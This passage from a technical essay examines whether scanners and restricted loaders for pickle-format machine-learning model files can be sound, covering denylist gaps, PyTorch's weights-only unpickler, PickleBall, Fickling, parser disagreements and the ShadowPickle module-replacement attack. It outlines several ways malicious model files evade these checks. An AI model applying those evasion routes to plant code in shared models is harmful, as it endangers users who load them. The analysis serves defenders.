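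Defenders can run the same search with the same resources, but to make a complete list they must find every gadget in every library the scanner's verdict covers, then search again whenever one of those libraries changes. An attacker can stop after finding one gadget that the target's scanner doesn't flag. A search that takes fewer resources therefore helps defenders close gaps faster, but they still can't know whether any remain.

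### Why ModelScan missed nine malicious files

PickleCloak's gadgets were the work of researchers trying to evade scanners. Kellas and colleagues instead tested ModelScan mostly on malicious files that others had identified on Hugging Face, adding two of their own that they designed to evade scanners. ModelScan passed nine of the 84 files, for these reasons:

| Cause | Files |
|---|---|
| The file used callables that weren't on the denylist | 5 |
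| The file loaded a further payload at run time, which ModelScan couldn't see by reading the file | 3 |
| The file contained several STOP instructions, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first | 1 |

The five files with unlisted callables show directly that the list is incomplete. The three that loaded more code at run time are closely related, because a callable that fetches and runs data can do harm even if the data isn't there to scan. ModelScan could block those callables, but an attacker could then look for others. Kellas and colleagues consider both causes fundamental to this kind of scanning and conclude that "the denylist cannot be complete".

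Loading the file with several STOP instructions in the ordinary way doesn't run its payload, because Python's pickle machine also stops at the first one. Another malicious pickle would have to load the rest of the file in a non-standard way. If a "safe" verdict covers only the ordinary loader, ModelScan's verdict on this file was correct, and the number of false negatives falls to eight. *DITTO* has since removed one of the 84 files from the malicious group, after manual inspection and a run in an isolated environment showed that loading it was harmless.

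### Adding each finding to the list

Scanner developers can reply that an incomplete list is still useful. When someone reports a gadget, the developers can add it to the list, and the updated scanner will block every file that names it. Protect AI did this with the gadgets that Liu and colleagues reported, accepting that it might block some harmless models. Industry regards continual updating as the "most balanced compromise between usability and security", according to the 2025 preprint of *The Art of Hide and Seek*.

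JFrog, which sells model scanning, prefers a denylist that specialist researchers keep up to date. It argues that strict allowlists slow development and tempt programmers to switch off the protection. In the same article, it concedes that denylists can't detect new kinds of attack and depend on researchers anticipating every malicious behaviour.

PickleScan has needed this kind of maintenance. GitLab's *GHSA-86cj-95qr-2p4f* (2025), a security advisory from August, reports that the scanner missed a dangerous function in PyTorch and links to version 0.0.28 for the fix. In December, GitLab's *GHSA-r8g5-cgf2-4m4m* (2025) reported a similar omission in NumPy, fixed in version 0.0.33. The web page *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* counts 58 published vulnerability records for the scanner since 2025, although these cover every type of flaw, not only names missing from its list.

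Maintainers can also block more than the reported function. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1785* (2026) describes how PickleScan blocked some functions in two standard modules but let an attacker use others. GCVE (2025) proposed blocking both modules entirely. Blocking a whole module can stop gadgets that nobody has found yet, but it risks rejecting legitimate files that use a harmless function from that module.

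These updates do reduce risk. Someone who copies a published attack will probably fail against a current scanner, and ModelScan caught 75 of the 84 files in Kellas and colleagues' test. New gadgets may also be rare in practice, since Liu and colleagues found none in the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2025. That is weak evidence about the whole site, though, because most of the malicious models that earlier studies found there had fewer than 200 downloads.

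But an update protects only against flaws that someone has reported, and only after the fix arrives. JFrog told PickleScan's maintainers about the submodule flaw on 29 June 2025, and they released the fix on 2 September, 65 days later. Anyone else who had found the flaw could have used it in the meantime. Files that passed an older version also keep their "safe" verdict until somebody scans them again.

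A list with one gap is as unsound as a list with a hundred, though it is much safer to use. In a fixed environment, repeated additions could eventually close every gap. A search that finds nothing new wouldn't prove that the list was complete, because the search might not recognise the remaining gadgets. To prove that, the maintainers would have to show that every callable left off the list was harmless.

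## Can a list of permitted functions give a sound verdict?

With an allowlist, maintainers have to show only that the listed callables are harmless, because the loader refuses all others. This is why PyTorch's weights-only unpickler blocks the kind of gadget that Liu and colleagues collected, as *ShadowPickle* points out, without PyTorch's developers needing to know about it.

If every callable on the list is harmless, we can prove that a file restricted to them is harmless too. The proof is short, and most of the work is checking its assumptions.

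### Fickling's criteria for a safe import

In September 2025, Trail of Bits added an allowlist to Fickling, its pickle analyser. The company had reviewed published attacks on pickle and concluded that a file can't carry an exploit if everything it imports meets four criteria:

- It can't run code or lead to code running, whether the code is Python source, a compiled object, a shell command or a hook that takes effect later.
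- It can't get or set the attributes or items of an object.
- It can't import other Python objects or get references to objects that Python has already loaded.
- It can't start another deserialisation routine, such as a second round of unpickling, even indirectly.

Forbidding code execution prevents direct harm. The rules on attributes and imports stop a file from using a permitted callable to reach a forbidden one, as it could with the look-up functions in Liu and colleagues' study. The rule on deserialisation is needed because an ordinary loader started from inside the file might not check the allowlist.

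These criteria suit a list A whose only forbidden action is running the attacker's code. A function that only deletes a file would meet all four. About half of Liu and colleagues' gadgets did something other than run arbitrary code, mostly reading or writing files, so forbidding such effects requires a fifth criterion. Fickling's reviewers may have applied one informally, since they permitted only imports they considered innocuous.

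To build the list, Trail of Bits collected 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most used the same few imports. The company then tested Fickling on clean files from public repositories and on malicious files made by injecting payloads into clean ones. Fickling caught 100% of the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones.

The 99% suggests that a short list can cover most popular models, though Trail of Bits doesn't say whether the clean test files included any of the 3,000 used to build the list. The 100% is weaker evidence of soundness, because an allowlist blocks any payload that needs an unlisted callable. The hard test would use payloads built entirely from permitted callables, and Trail of Bits doesn't report trying any.

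### A proof by induction

Trail of Bits arrived at its criteria by studying attacks that people had already found. A proof would cover the others as well. One way to get it is by induction on the number of instructions that the pickle machine has carried out, showing that the following condition is true at the start and that no instruction can make it false:

> No forbidden action has happened, and every object the file can reach is a plain value, a permitted callable, or something permitted callables have made from these.

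Before the first instruction, the stack and the memo are empty, so the condition holds. Now suppose that it holds after k instructions. The next instruction does one of these things:

- It pushes a plain value, such as a number, or rearranges what is already there. This does no harm and adds nothing new in kind.
- It fetches a callable by name. The loader refuses any name that isn't on the list, so the machine can only push a permitted callable.
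- It calls something on the stack. The loader checks that this is a permitted callable. Permitted callables are harmless whatever their arguments, and the result is something that a permitted callable has made.
- It changes an existing object by adding items or setting its state. If the machine only stores data in the object, this too is harmless.

The condition therefore holds after k + 1 instructions and, by induction, at every point up to the end of the file. The argument doesn't depend on predicting what the file computes, so it doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem. If a permitted call never returns, loading hangs, but no forbidden action occurs. The method is incomplete because the loader rejects every harmless file that names an unlisted callable.

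The proof also covers attacks that combine several permitted calls. Any such attack has to perform its first forbidden action during some instruction, and the induction shows that no instruction can perform one. But the proof works only if each permitted function is harmless for every argument the file can construct and in every state that earlier calls can leave behind. Suppose that one permitted function starts the program named in a global setting, which is normally empty, and that a second permitted function can change that setting. An auditor who tried each function separately in a fresh copy of Python might pass both, but together they would run any program the attacker chose.

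### What the proof assumes

Spelled out, the argument needs five things to be true:

- The loader checks the list at every point where a file could obtain or call a callable.
- Every permitted callable is harmless, in the strong sense just described.
- Instructions that change objects only store data in them.
- The loader sends the whole file through this checked machine, and the machine's own code has no bugs that let a file corrupt memory.
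- On the user's computer, each name on the list refers to the code that the auditors examined.

The assumption about names depends on the environment, and *ShadowPickle* breaks it by replacing a permitted module on the machine that loads the file. The other four assumptions depend on the loader and the list, so a reviewer can check them by reading code.

### How the weights-only unpickler checks a file

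PyTorch introduced the weights-only unpickler in version 1.13, in late 2022. It is a separate implementation of the pickle machine, written to load state dicts and little else. In version 2.6.0, PyTorch's source code recognises 34 instructions and stops with an error at any other. These are the ones that matter for the proof:

| Instruction | What the weights-only unpickler does |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL (fetch a callable by name) | looks up the name in a dictionary of permitted callables and pushes what it finds there |
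| REDUCE (call a function) | checks that the function on the stack is in the dictionary, then calls it |
| NEWOBJ (create an object of a class) | checks that the class is in the dictionary |
| BUILD (set an object's state) | checks the object's exact type, then sets the state in a way that depends on the type |
| APPEND (add to a list) | accepts only lists |
| SETITEM (store a value under a key) | stores the value in whatever object is on the stack, with no check on its type |

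The dictionary contains PyTorch's tensor, storage and number types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and a few standard Python types. GLOBAL only looks names up in this dictionary, so a file can't make the unpickler import a module and run its top-level code. REDUCE repeats the check in case the function reached the stack some other way, for instance as the result of an earlier call. The assumption that the loader checks every fetch and every call seems to hold for this machine.

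BUILD is harder to make safe, because in Python's ordinary unpickler it either calls the object's own state-setting method or writes directly into the object's attributes. For each class on the list, an auditor therefore has to check the state-setting method as well as the constructor, and consider what could go wrong if an attacker chose the attributes. The weights-only unpickler restricts what BUILD can do according to the object's type. It sets a plain tensor's data through one fixed method, adds new attributes to an ordered dictionary, and raises an error for an object of any unlisted type.

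That error can also occur for a class that the file never names, if a permitted function creates an object of that class during loading. Loading may therefore still fail at BUILD even if the user has permitted everything that PyTorch's static listing tool reports.

Users can extend the dictionary, and PyTorch's documentation asks them to add only what they trust. Adding a class lets a file create objects of that class and set their state. A denylist keeps four of Python's system modules blocked whatever the user adds, but a user could still permit a gadget from any other module. Fickling has a similar option. Its documentation, PyPI's *Fickling*, says users must make sure that an added import can't run an attacker's code, and those who don't know how can ask the developers to review it. With either tool, whoever adds a callable becomes responsible for showing that it is harmless.

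### The same check without loading the file

A static scanner has less to go on than a loader like the weights-only unpickler, but for the limited instructions this unpickler accepts, reading the file is nearly enough. GLOBAL's module and function names appear in the file immediately after the instruction. Ordinary pickles can also use an instruction that takes the names from the stack, where an earlier call could have assembled them, but the weights-only unpickler doesn't support it. A tool can therefore list everything the file will ever fetch in a single pass. PyTorch's listing tool does this, and stops with an error if it meets an instruction outside the 34.

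A scanner could pass only files that use these instructions and name only permitted callables. The induction would then apply to its verdict, provided that the auditors had also worked out which types the permitted callables can return and what BUILD and SETITEM can do to objects of those types in the user's loader. The choice of loader matters because Python's ordinary one doesn't restrict BUILD by type. Within these limits, a sound static scanner for plain PyTorch weights is possible, but the proof assumes that the permitted callables and the loader can be trusted, which still has to be established.

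### How PickleBall derives a list from a library

PyTorch's fixed list omits functions that many benign models need. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickles. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a callable that the weights-only unpickler blocks. Those 219 repositories accounted for only 36 such callables, many from major libraries such as NumPy. Somebody could add all 36 to the list, but would have to audit each one first.

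PickleBall produces a separate list for each library automatically. A harmless pickle uses callables only to create objects and fill in their attributes. The program that saved the model would reveal which callables these were, but developers don't publish it with the model. They do publish the library, and its class definitions show most of what a saved object can contain. PickleBall starts from the class of the model that the user expects to load and builds two lists, permitted imports and permitted calls:

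1. Put the model's class in a queue.
2. Take a class from the queue. If it defines a `__reduce__` method, add the callable that the method returns to both lists. Put the classes of the callable's arguments in the queue.
3. If the class doesn't define `__reduce__`, add the class itself to the permitted imports only. Put its subclasses and the classes of its attributes in the queue.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty. A class can enter the queue only once, so the process always ends.

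Kellas and colleagues use a made-up library as an example. Its tensor class relies on a weight-reading function, and its class `Model` has one attribute, a tensor. PickleBall would first permit the import of `Model` and queue the tensor class. It would then find the tensor's `__reduce__` method and permit both importing and calling the weight-reading function. A pickle that imported or called anything else would violate the policy.

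Keeping separate lists for imports and calls greatly limits what an attacker can use. For the 16 real libraries in the study, the policies permitted 767 to 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls. REDUCE can't call a callable that is only on the import list, though a file can still use it as a reference or as a class from which the machine creates a blank object. PickleBall also stops BUILD from changing an object's recorded name, since a file could otherwise disguise an import-only callable as one it may call.

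PickleBall enforces the import list lazily. When a file contains an unlisted import, the loader puts an inert stand-in on the stack instead of stopping. The stand-in records the import's name and raises a security error if anything later tries to use the stand-in. Many models carry leftover training metadata, such as optimiser details, that isn't needed to run them. Twelve models from the text-processing library flair contained such unlisted objects and still loaded, because nothing used the stand-ins. The proof holds just as it would if the loader refused the import, because the unlisted code never runs.

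### Needed is not the same as harmless

The induction requires permitted callables to be harmless, but PickleBall permits callables because the library needs them. In the made-up library, the policy permits the weight-reading function, which takes a file name as its argument, and an attacker who writes the pickle can choose that name. Whether this matters depends on what the function does with a file that doesn't contain weights, which PickleBall doesn't check.

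Kellas and colleagues guarantee only that, if PickleBall has correct information about the library's types, it raises an error whenever a file calls something the model doesn't need. They also say that this information is never fully correct. Python lets a program change the type of a variable or add attributes to an object while it runs, so an analysis of the source code will miss some types and include others that never occur. They call the resulting policies "unsound and incomplete". Missing types lead to false positives, and superfluous types add callables to the permitted list, which is dangerous only if one of those callables can do harm.

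PickleBall's analysis can't follow much of PyTorch, because that code is written in C or chooses functions at run time. For PyTorch's own classes, PickleBall therefore takes entries from the weights-only unpickler's list instead of deriving them from source code. This probably explains why nearly every library has the same 61 permitted calls. If the unpickler's list permits something unsafe, PickleBall is likely to permit it too.

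For Fickling's list, Trail of Bits checked by hand whether imports were harmless, but only those found in 3,000 files. PickleBall analyzes a whole library in a median of 14 seconds, but it doesn't check whether what it permits is harmless. An expert could manage to apply Fickling's criteria to PickleBall's 61 or so permitted calls, but checking the constructors and state-setting methods of a thousand permitted imports would take much longer.

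### Results on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with the weights-only unpickler on the same files. The harmless models came from 16 libraries. For each library, they wrote a program that loaded a model and used it once, and they counted a success only if the output matched the output from Python's ordinary loader. They also tested all 84 malicious files against every library's policy.

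Neither loader ran a malicious payload. The weights-only unpickler blocked 95 of the 252 harmless models (37.7%) and PickleBall blocked 51 (20.2%). The difference comes from a few libraries:

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by the weights-only unpickler | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
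| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

For any given library, the weights-only unpickler loaded either every model or none. PickleBall did worse than the weights-only unpickler on MeloTTS because that library loads a second pickle when it runs the model, and that pickle calls something the policy doesn't allow.

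The two YOLO libraries account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 refusals because some of their files refer to a class by a shortened module path, while the policy lists the full one. Of the other 189 models, PickleBall refused 7 (about 4%) and the weights-only unpickler refused 32 (about 17%). The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on how many YOLO models the sample included, and better handling of names might remove most of PickleBall's false positives.

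The result on malicious files needs more caution because none of the 84 files contains an attack that uses only permitted functions. They all call functions that a legitimate model does not need, so they test whether the loaders enforce their lists, and both loaders do.

### Two flaws in the weights-only unpickler

A flaw in PyTorch shows how much such a test can miss. In versions up to 2.5.1, a model file could run an attacker's code even if the user had asked for weights-only loading, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. The database rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found the flaw and noted in the original report, published as OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), that PyTorch's documentation described the weights-only setting as safe.

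The attack bypassed the allowlist. Zhou and Song (2025), in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, explained that PyTorch's load function still accepted TorchScript files when the user had chosen weights-only loading. TorchScript programs run in their own interpreter, so the weights-only unpickler's checks on the pickle machine's instructions did not cover them. The proof's false assumption was that the whole file goes through the pickle machine. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

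Zhou also discovered a second flaw, in the unpickler itself. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) lists two missing checks. The unpickler let a file use SETITEM, which is meant for filling dictionaries, on other kinds of object. It also failed to compare the amount of data a file declared with the amount it contained. Either gap could corrupt memory, and NVD's *CVE-2026-24747*, the US government's record of the flaw, adds that this could lead to arbitrary code execution. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

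The table of instructions above shows the SETITEM gap. The code for APPEND rejects anything that isn't a list, but the code for SETITEM has no such test. This breaks the assumption that instructions which change objects only store data in them. Memory corruption is particularly damaging to the proof because the induction tracks objects at the level of Python. Once a file can overwrite memory directly, the stack may contain things that no instruction put there, and a list of permitted names no longer limits what the file can do.

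Every version of the weights-only unpickler before 2.10.0 had this flaw, including any version that Kellas and colleagues could have tested in 2025. All 84 of their malicious files failed against the flawed loader because none of them exploited the flaw.

PyTorch meanwhile added the limits of weights-only loading to its documentation in October 2025, six months after the disclosure of the TorchScript flaw. The current text describes the setting only as narrowing the opportunities for remote code execution. It also warns that a file can load without a problem and still produce an object that later code isn't written to handle. For instance, a user's program might use a tensor of positions from the file to build a sparse tensor, which stores only its non-zero entries. If the positions are out of range, the program may read or write outside the tensor's memory. A guarantee about loading doesn't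 cover this error, because loading has already finished.

### Can permitted callables be combined into an attack?

Neither flaw involved a permitted callable that was dangerous by itself. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether any such callables exist, or whether an attacker could combine several permitted ones to do harm. They compare such a combination to a return-to-libc attack, in which an attacker who can't add new code calls functions already in the program, in an order and with arguments its developers never intended. In 2025 they knew of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only unpickler. Part of the answer is now known, because a file can exploit the SETITEM flaw while staying within the allowlist. But that flaw came from a carelessly implemented instruction, so it is little evidence about whether the callables are safe.

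Huang, Huang and Huang (2022), in *Pain Pickle*, looked for ways around the allowlists of handwritten restricted loaders in software other than machine learning. According to Kellas and colleagues, the paper catalogues mistakes in these loaders and gives strategies for exploiting them. Some loaders let a file start from a permitted object and follow a chain of attributes to a forbidden one, or pull a forbidden object out of a container. PickleBall and the weights-only unpickler rule out both by design. Against a loader without such mistakes, the method of Huang and colleagues offers no automation, so somebody has to read through the list and look for a dangerous entry.

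That is encouraging because it reduces the problem to checking a finite list, but it doesn't show that the listed functions are harmless. PickleCloak, Liu and colleagues' gadget finder, could in principle search the permitted callables as it searched whole libraries. Finding nothing would prove little, though, because its analysis discards some functions that turn out to be exploitable. A proof needs an analysis that rejects every callable it can't show to be harmless. Kellas and colleagues list automatically recognizing dangerous callables as future work.

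### Do these failures refute allowlists?

The two flaws Zhou reported show that today's loaders are not sound, but they don't invalidate the induction. Each flaw made one of the induction's assumptions false in code that PyTorch's developers control, and they could make the assumption true again by changing that code. A denylist can't be corrected this way, because a new package can defeat it even if the scanner's code is perfect.

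There is still good reason to doubt that any particular allowlist is sound. PyTorch is a large library, much of it written in languages where a missing check can corrupt memory. Nobody has shown that every function an allowlist permits is safe with arguments chosen by an attacker, as a proof of soundness would require. Zhou and Song remark that the weights-only setting had gone unchallenged for years before they looked at it. Two serious flaws were then found within ten months, and more may well follow. The setting now protects users well against the malicious models that people have actually found, but it may not stop an attacker who looks for the next missing check.

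Pressure to accept more models also makes soundness harder to maintain. When the weights-only unpickler refuses a file, PyTorch's error message gives users who trust the file's source the option of turning off the restrictions or adding the missing callables to the list. Trail of Bits intends to keep extending Fickling's list to reduce false positives. Somebody must show that each added callable is harmless, and some callables that legitimate models use can't meet that standard. Fickling's criteria exclude any callable that gets attributes, so a scanner whose list follows them must refuse the YOLO models in *DITTO*'s test, which need Python's built-in function for looking up attributes.

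One option is to change which object the loader supplies for a given name. The weights-only unpickler already does this for some old storage classes, which the dictionary replaces with simple substitutes. A loader could likewise replace the look-up function with a version that returns only parts of the network being loaded. Someone would have to write and audit a substitute for each such function, and the guarantee would apply only to users whose loader makes the substitution.

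## Does a scan still hold when the file is loaded on another machine?

A model-sharing site scans a file once, and people then load it on many machines. The scan result holds on those machines only if the scanner read the same instructions that the loader executes. Each name in the file must also refer to the same code on the user's machine as it did when someone judged that name harmless. Even a perfect allowlist depends on both conditions, and researchers have made each one fail.

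### Finding the pickle

A scanner has to find a pickle before it can check it. Machine-learning frameworks pack pickles into archives, compress them, or put one archive inside another, and each framework has its own code for unpacking the result. Liu and colleagues, who built the gadget finder PickleCloak, call each route from a framework's load function to Python's unpickling code a loading path. They looked for loading paths in 43 frameworks and found them in five: NumPy, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras, Joblib (a library for saving Python objects) and NeMo (NVIDIA's toolkit for building AI models). They then read the code by hand and counted 22 distinct paths.

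Some of these paths are little known. PyTorch can still load models in an old archive format that it stopped writing years ago, and joblib can load pickles compressed in any of six ways. A scanner that doesn't handle one of these formats can't compare the names in such a file with a list.

To test this, Liu and colleagues gave every file a payload that any scanner should flag once it finds the pickle. The four scanners from their gadget tests all missed the payload on 19 of the 22 paths. Protect AI's scanner did best, but it covered only three paths, and not all of those completely.

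Framework developers could remove some of the paths, but they don't always want to. Keras closed one in version 3.9.0. The developers of TorchServe, which runs PyTorch models on servers, replied that the one in their tool was an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one path in NeMo and postponed work on another because it couldn't fix it "without rendering the application unusable".

A scanner can also find the pickle and then fail to finish reading it. Liu and colleagues searched the scanners' code and its libraries for places where a malformed file causes an exception, an error that interrupts the program. They wrote a file to trigger each exception and kept the files that a framework could still load. This left nine exceptions, seven of which defeated all four scanners. Six come from Python's standard ZIP library, which the scanners use. PyTorch has its own ZIP reader, which accepts some archives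 that the standard one rejects. The other three come from the scanners' own handling of pickle instructions.

A scanner could avoid most of these failures simply by rejecting every file that it can't recognise and read to the end. This would block some harmless files in unusual formats, but a scanner can do that and still be sound. The scanners were unsound here because a scan that stopped early, or never found the pickle, could end without a warning.

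### When a scanner reads the whole file and gets it wrong

Rejecting unreadable files doesn't help if the scanner reads a file to the end but parses it incorrectly. This happened to Fickling, Trail of Bits' pickle analyser. Fickling translates a pickle's instructions into a syntax tree, a structured representation of equivalent Python code, and then analyses the tree. According to GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-22612* (January 2026), the translation dropped some imports before the analysis began.

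The dropped imports were of Python's built-in functions. Ordinary Python code can use these without importing them, so the tree was still a reasonable translation for a human reader. But the analysis looked for dangerous callables in the import statements. A longer description of the flaw from the security company Mondoo shows that Fickling's list of unsafe modules included the module these functions come from, but the tree contained no import to check against the list. Trail of Bits fixed the flaw in version 0.1.7.

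In February, GitLab's *GHSA-mxhj-88fx-4pcv* (2026) reported another gap in the translation. If a file made a call with a particular pickle instruction and then discarded the result, the call disappeared from the tree. None of Fickling's nine analyses could detect it, so Fickling could report "likely safe" for a file that opened network connections or accessed other files on the machine. Version 0.1.8 fixed this. GitLab classifies the flaw as an "interpretation conflict", meaning that two programs process the same input differently.

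Such conflicts are older than model files. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes a 1998 paper by Ptacek and Newsham on systems that watch network traffic for attacks. An attacker could send traffic that the monitoring system assembled into one message and the target computer into another, so the monitor would approve a message that the target never received.

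### Proving that two parsers agree

A parser turns a sequence of bytes into structured content, such as a list of instructions. We would like to prove that the scanner's parser and the loader's parser agree on every file, but no procedure can decide this for every pair of parsers, even if both always finish.

To see why, take any parser A and any machine M. Build a second parser, B, that works like A with one addition. Given a file of n bytes, B first runs M for n steps, and if M has halted by then, B returns something different from A. Otherwise it returns the same result. If M halts after k steps, A and B disagree on every file of at least k bytes. Therefore:

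> A and B agree on every file if and only if M never halts.

A procedure that could compare any two parsers would solve the halting problem, so none exists.

Real parsers don't contain hidden machines, and some formats are simple enough for a general method. Sassaman and colleagues treat the valid inputs to a program as a language and ask what kind of grammar describes it. Recognising the simplest languages, called regular, takes only a fixed amount of memory. Deterministic context-free languages can also contain nested structures, such as matching brackets, and recognising them takes a stack. A procedure can decide whether two regular grammars, or two deterministic context-free grammars, describe the same language. For more expressive kinds, such as context-free grammars that allow ambiguity, no procedure can do so in every case.

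ZIP archives and pickles use length fields, which give the size of the data that follows. Jakoby, Leuther and Lucks, in a paper for the LangSec Workshop, point out that languages with length fields are not context-free, so the usual methods for context-free languages don't directly apply. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith describe a technical way around this in *Seventy Years of Parsing* (2026). Most real formats limit the size of their length fields, so they allow only finitely many valid files, and one could in principle compare two parsers by trying every file. But a table of all the files could have more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

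Two parsers can also accept exactly the same files and still read different contents from them. Sassaman and colleagues give an example involving the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Three parsers all considered a certificate with several names valid, but the software library OpenSSL returned only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted two of them, and Firefox accepted every possible name.

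A sound scanner needs less than full agreement, however, because it can reject any file that it might misread. It is enough that:

> For every file F that the scanner passes, the instructions it read from F are the ones that the loader will carry out.

The scanner's developers can therefore choose a narrow part of the format, such as one archive layout with no compression and a short list of pickle instructions, and prove that the scanner and loader agree only for files of that kind. Sassaman and colleagues recommend a similar approach for databases that accept queries from strangers, which is to define the small part of the query language that the application needs and generate a parser from its grammar. A scanner could also reuse the loader's parsing code, or write a new file containing only what it parsed, for people to load instead of the original. With any of these methods, the proof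 covers particular versions of the loader, so a new release that reads files differently needs another check.

### When a name refers to different code

Suppose the scanner reads every instruction correctly. The file still contains only the names of callables, and the code is on the user's machine. In *ShadowPickle*, published in July 2026, researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design tested three attacks that exploit this:

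- The file calls a function from an existing package that can run commands, and the victim has to install the package. The researchers used 20 packages from PyPI, Python's public package repository.
- The file calls a function in a separate Python file, which the victim downloads along with the model.
- The victim installs a package that replaces a standard Python module. The replacement contains a class that allowlists permit, altered so that it also runs any text it receives as code.

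The test set contained 1,000 malicious files of each type, made by adding payloads to popular text-generation models, and 3,000 harmless models. Five open-source tools were run on every file, and the table shows how many files each tool flagged or refused to load.

| Tool | Harmless models (3,000) | Existing package (1,000) | Separate file (1,000) | Replaced module (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
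| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 2,834 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weights-only unpickler | 54 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 |
| ModelTracer | 0 | 907 | 953 | 821 |

PickleScan and ModelScan passed every malicious file because their denylists didn't include the names the files used. The weights-only unpickler stopped every attack that used an existing package or a separate file, because the names in those attacks weren't on its allowlist. These attacks could work only if the victim also turned off the restrictions, and a model can come with instructions to do so.

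Replacing a permitted module defeats the allowlist itself. The weights-only unpickler refused 39 files, but only because they happened to contain a combination of instructions that it doesn't allow. When the researchers moved the payload, it refused none. The attack also got past all five scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files.

ModelTracer instead loads the file and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to start another program. Replacing a module doesn't hide these requests, so ModelTracer caught 821 of the 1,000 files. But it also uses a denylist, in this case of system calls. It missed payloads that only read a file and printed the contents, because harmless programs constantly make the same requests.

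### Was this the first attack to get past weights-only loading?

*ShadowPickle* says the replaced module is the first attack, as far as its authors know, to evade the weights-only unpickler. This is wrong if it means any attack that runs code despite weights-only loading. CVE-2025-32434, a TorchScript flaw that Zhou reported in 2025 and *ShadowPickle* doesn't mention, did the same thing more than a year earlier without requiring the victim to install anything.

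*ShadowPickle* may well describe the first published attack to succeed through PyTorch's weights-only unpickler without needing a bug in it. The unpickler checks the name, finds it on the list of allowed names and makes the call, as its developers intended. The TorchScript flaw, by contrast, avoided the unpickler, and PyTorch had already fixed it in the version that *ShadowPickle* tested.

### Is a replaced module a fair counterexample?

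This attack requires the victim to install a hostile package first. A package that can replace a standard Python module can usually run its own code, either during installation or when a program next imports the module. The attacker may therefore control the machine before the victim loads any model, so it seems unfair to blame the model scanner. Liu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their study.

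People do install packages because a model's page tells them to. *ShadowPickle* found a file listing required packages in 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face, which is only about 1% but makes such a request look normal. Splitting the attack between the package and the model also helps the attacker. The package contains no particular payload, only a class that runs whatever text it receives as code, while the model contains the text and calls only a permitted class. A careful reviewer of the package would still have good reason to suspect that class.

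The attack refutes a "safe" verdict only if the verdict covered the victim's environment. If it covered only loading in E, a standard Python installation with certain packages, the verdict is still true after the victim installs the hostile package, but it no longer applies because the victim is no longer using E. The induction for allowlists still holds for the same reason. But a public website that labels a file "safe" without naming an environment invites users to think that the label covers their own machines, so the attack is a fair counterexample to that label.

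The environment can also change without any hostile package. Suppose auditors approve a library function, and the next version of the library gives it an option to run a command. An attacker can then target anyone who upgrades just by publishing a model that uses this option. The same can happen if a function that the approved one calls changes. A verdict about E must therefore fix the versions of the permitted callables and of all the code they rely on.

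*ShadowPickle* proposes having the loader check its environment. Its modified weights-only unpickler looks at where Python found each permitted standard module, and refuses to load the file if any came from the directory for third-party packages. This caught all 1,000 replaced-module files and left false positives at 54. However, it checks each module's location and not its contents, so a hostile package that could write to Python's own directory would pass. The check also runs in the same Python process as the replaced module, which could interfere with it. A check that ran outside that process and compared the modules with known good copies would be harder to defeat.

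### Why Fickling flagged nearly every harmless model

Fickling flagged all 1,000 replaced-module files, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless models, so the result is weak evidence that it can detect the attack. It crashed on 24 of the 166 harmless models counted as passed. Trail of Bits had reported that Fickling passed 99% of clean files.

The two tests probably used different parts of Fickling. *ShadowPickle* used its general safety analysis and found that the weights-only unpickler permits the imports the analysis flagged most often. Nearly every PyTorch model needs some of these imports. Trail of Bits' machine-learning allowlist came from popular models, so it should contain the common ones. If *ShadowPickle* had used that allowlist, most of its harmless models would presumably have passed.

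*ShadowPickle* reports that adding PyTorch's allowlist to Fickling reduced the number of false positives only to 2,374. In almost all of these cases, Fickling now gave the file the milder label "suspicious" because of how it used its data. The paper still counts these files as flagged. Much of the difference between two published error rates can therefore come from how strict a threshold each one uses.

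Once PyTorch's allowlist was added, Fickling missed all 1,000 replaced-module files until the researchers also gave it the environment check. Its earlier success had come from rejecting almost everything, including the class that the allowlist permits. Oddly, the version with the allowlist but no environment check flagged 79% of the harmless models and none of the malicious files made from similar ones. The researchers may have counted the "suspicious" label differently in the two groups.

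### Checking before loading and during it

A scanner has to predict what will happen on another machine, while a tool that checks the file during loading can observe it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) works out what each approach can achieve in theory. It defines a static analysis as one that accepts or rejects a program in finite time before the program runs. An execution monitor, by its definition, watches the program run and intervenes when the next action would break the rules.

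Static analysis can enforce exactly the rules that are decidable, meaning that a procedure can determine whether any given program obeys them. A monitor can enforce these too, by running the same analysis when the program starts. It can also enforce some undecidable rules, such as a ban on writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. No procedure can predict for every program whether it will ever write there, but a monitor can block the write when the program attempts it.

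A pickle can be written to simulate a machine M and then perform a forbidden action. A monitor can let the simulation run and intervene only if M halts, but a sound static scanner has to reject some files of this kind that are harmless because M never halts.

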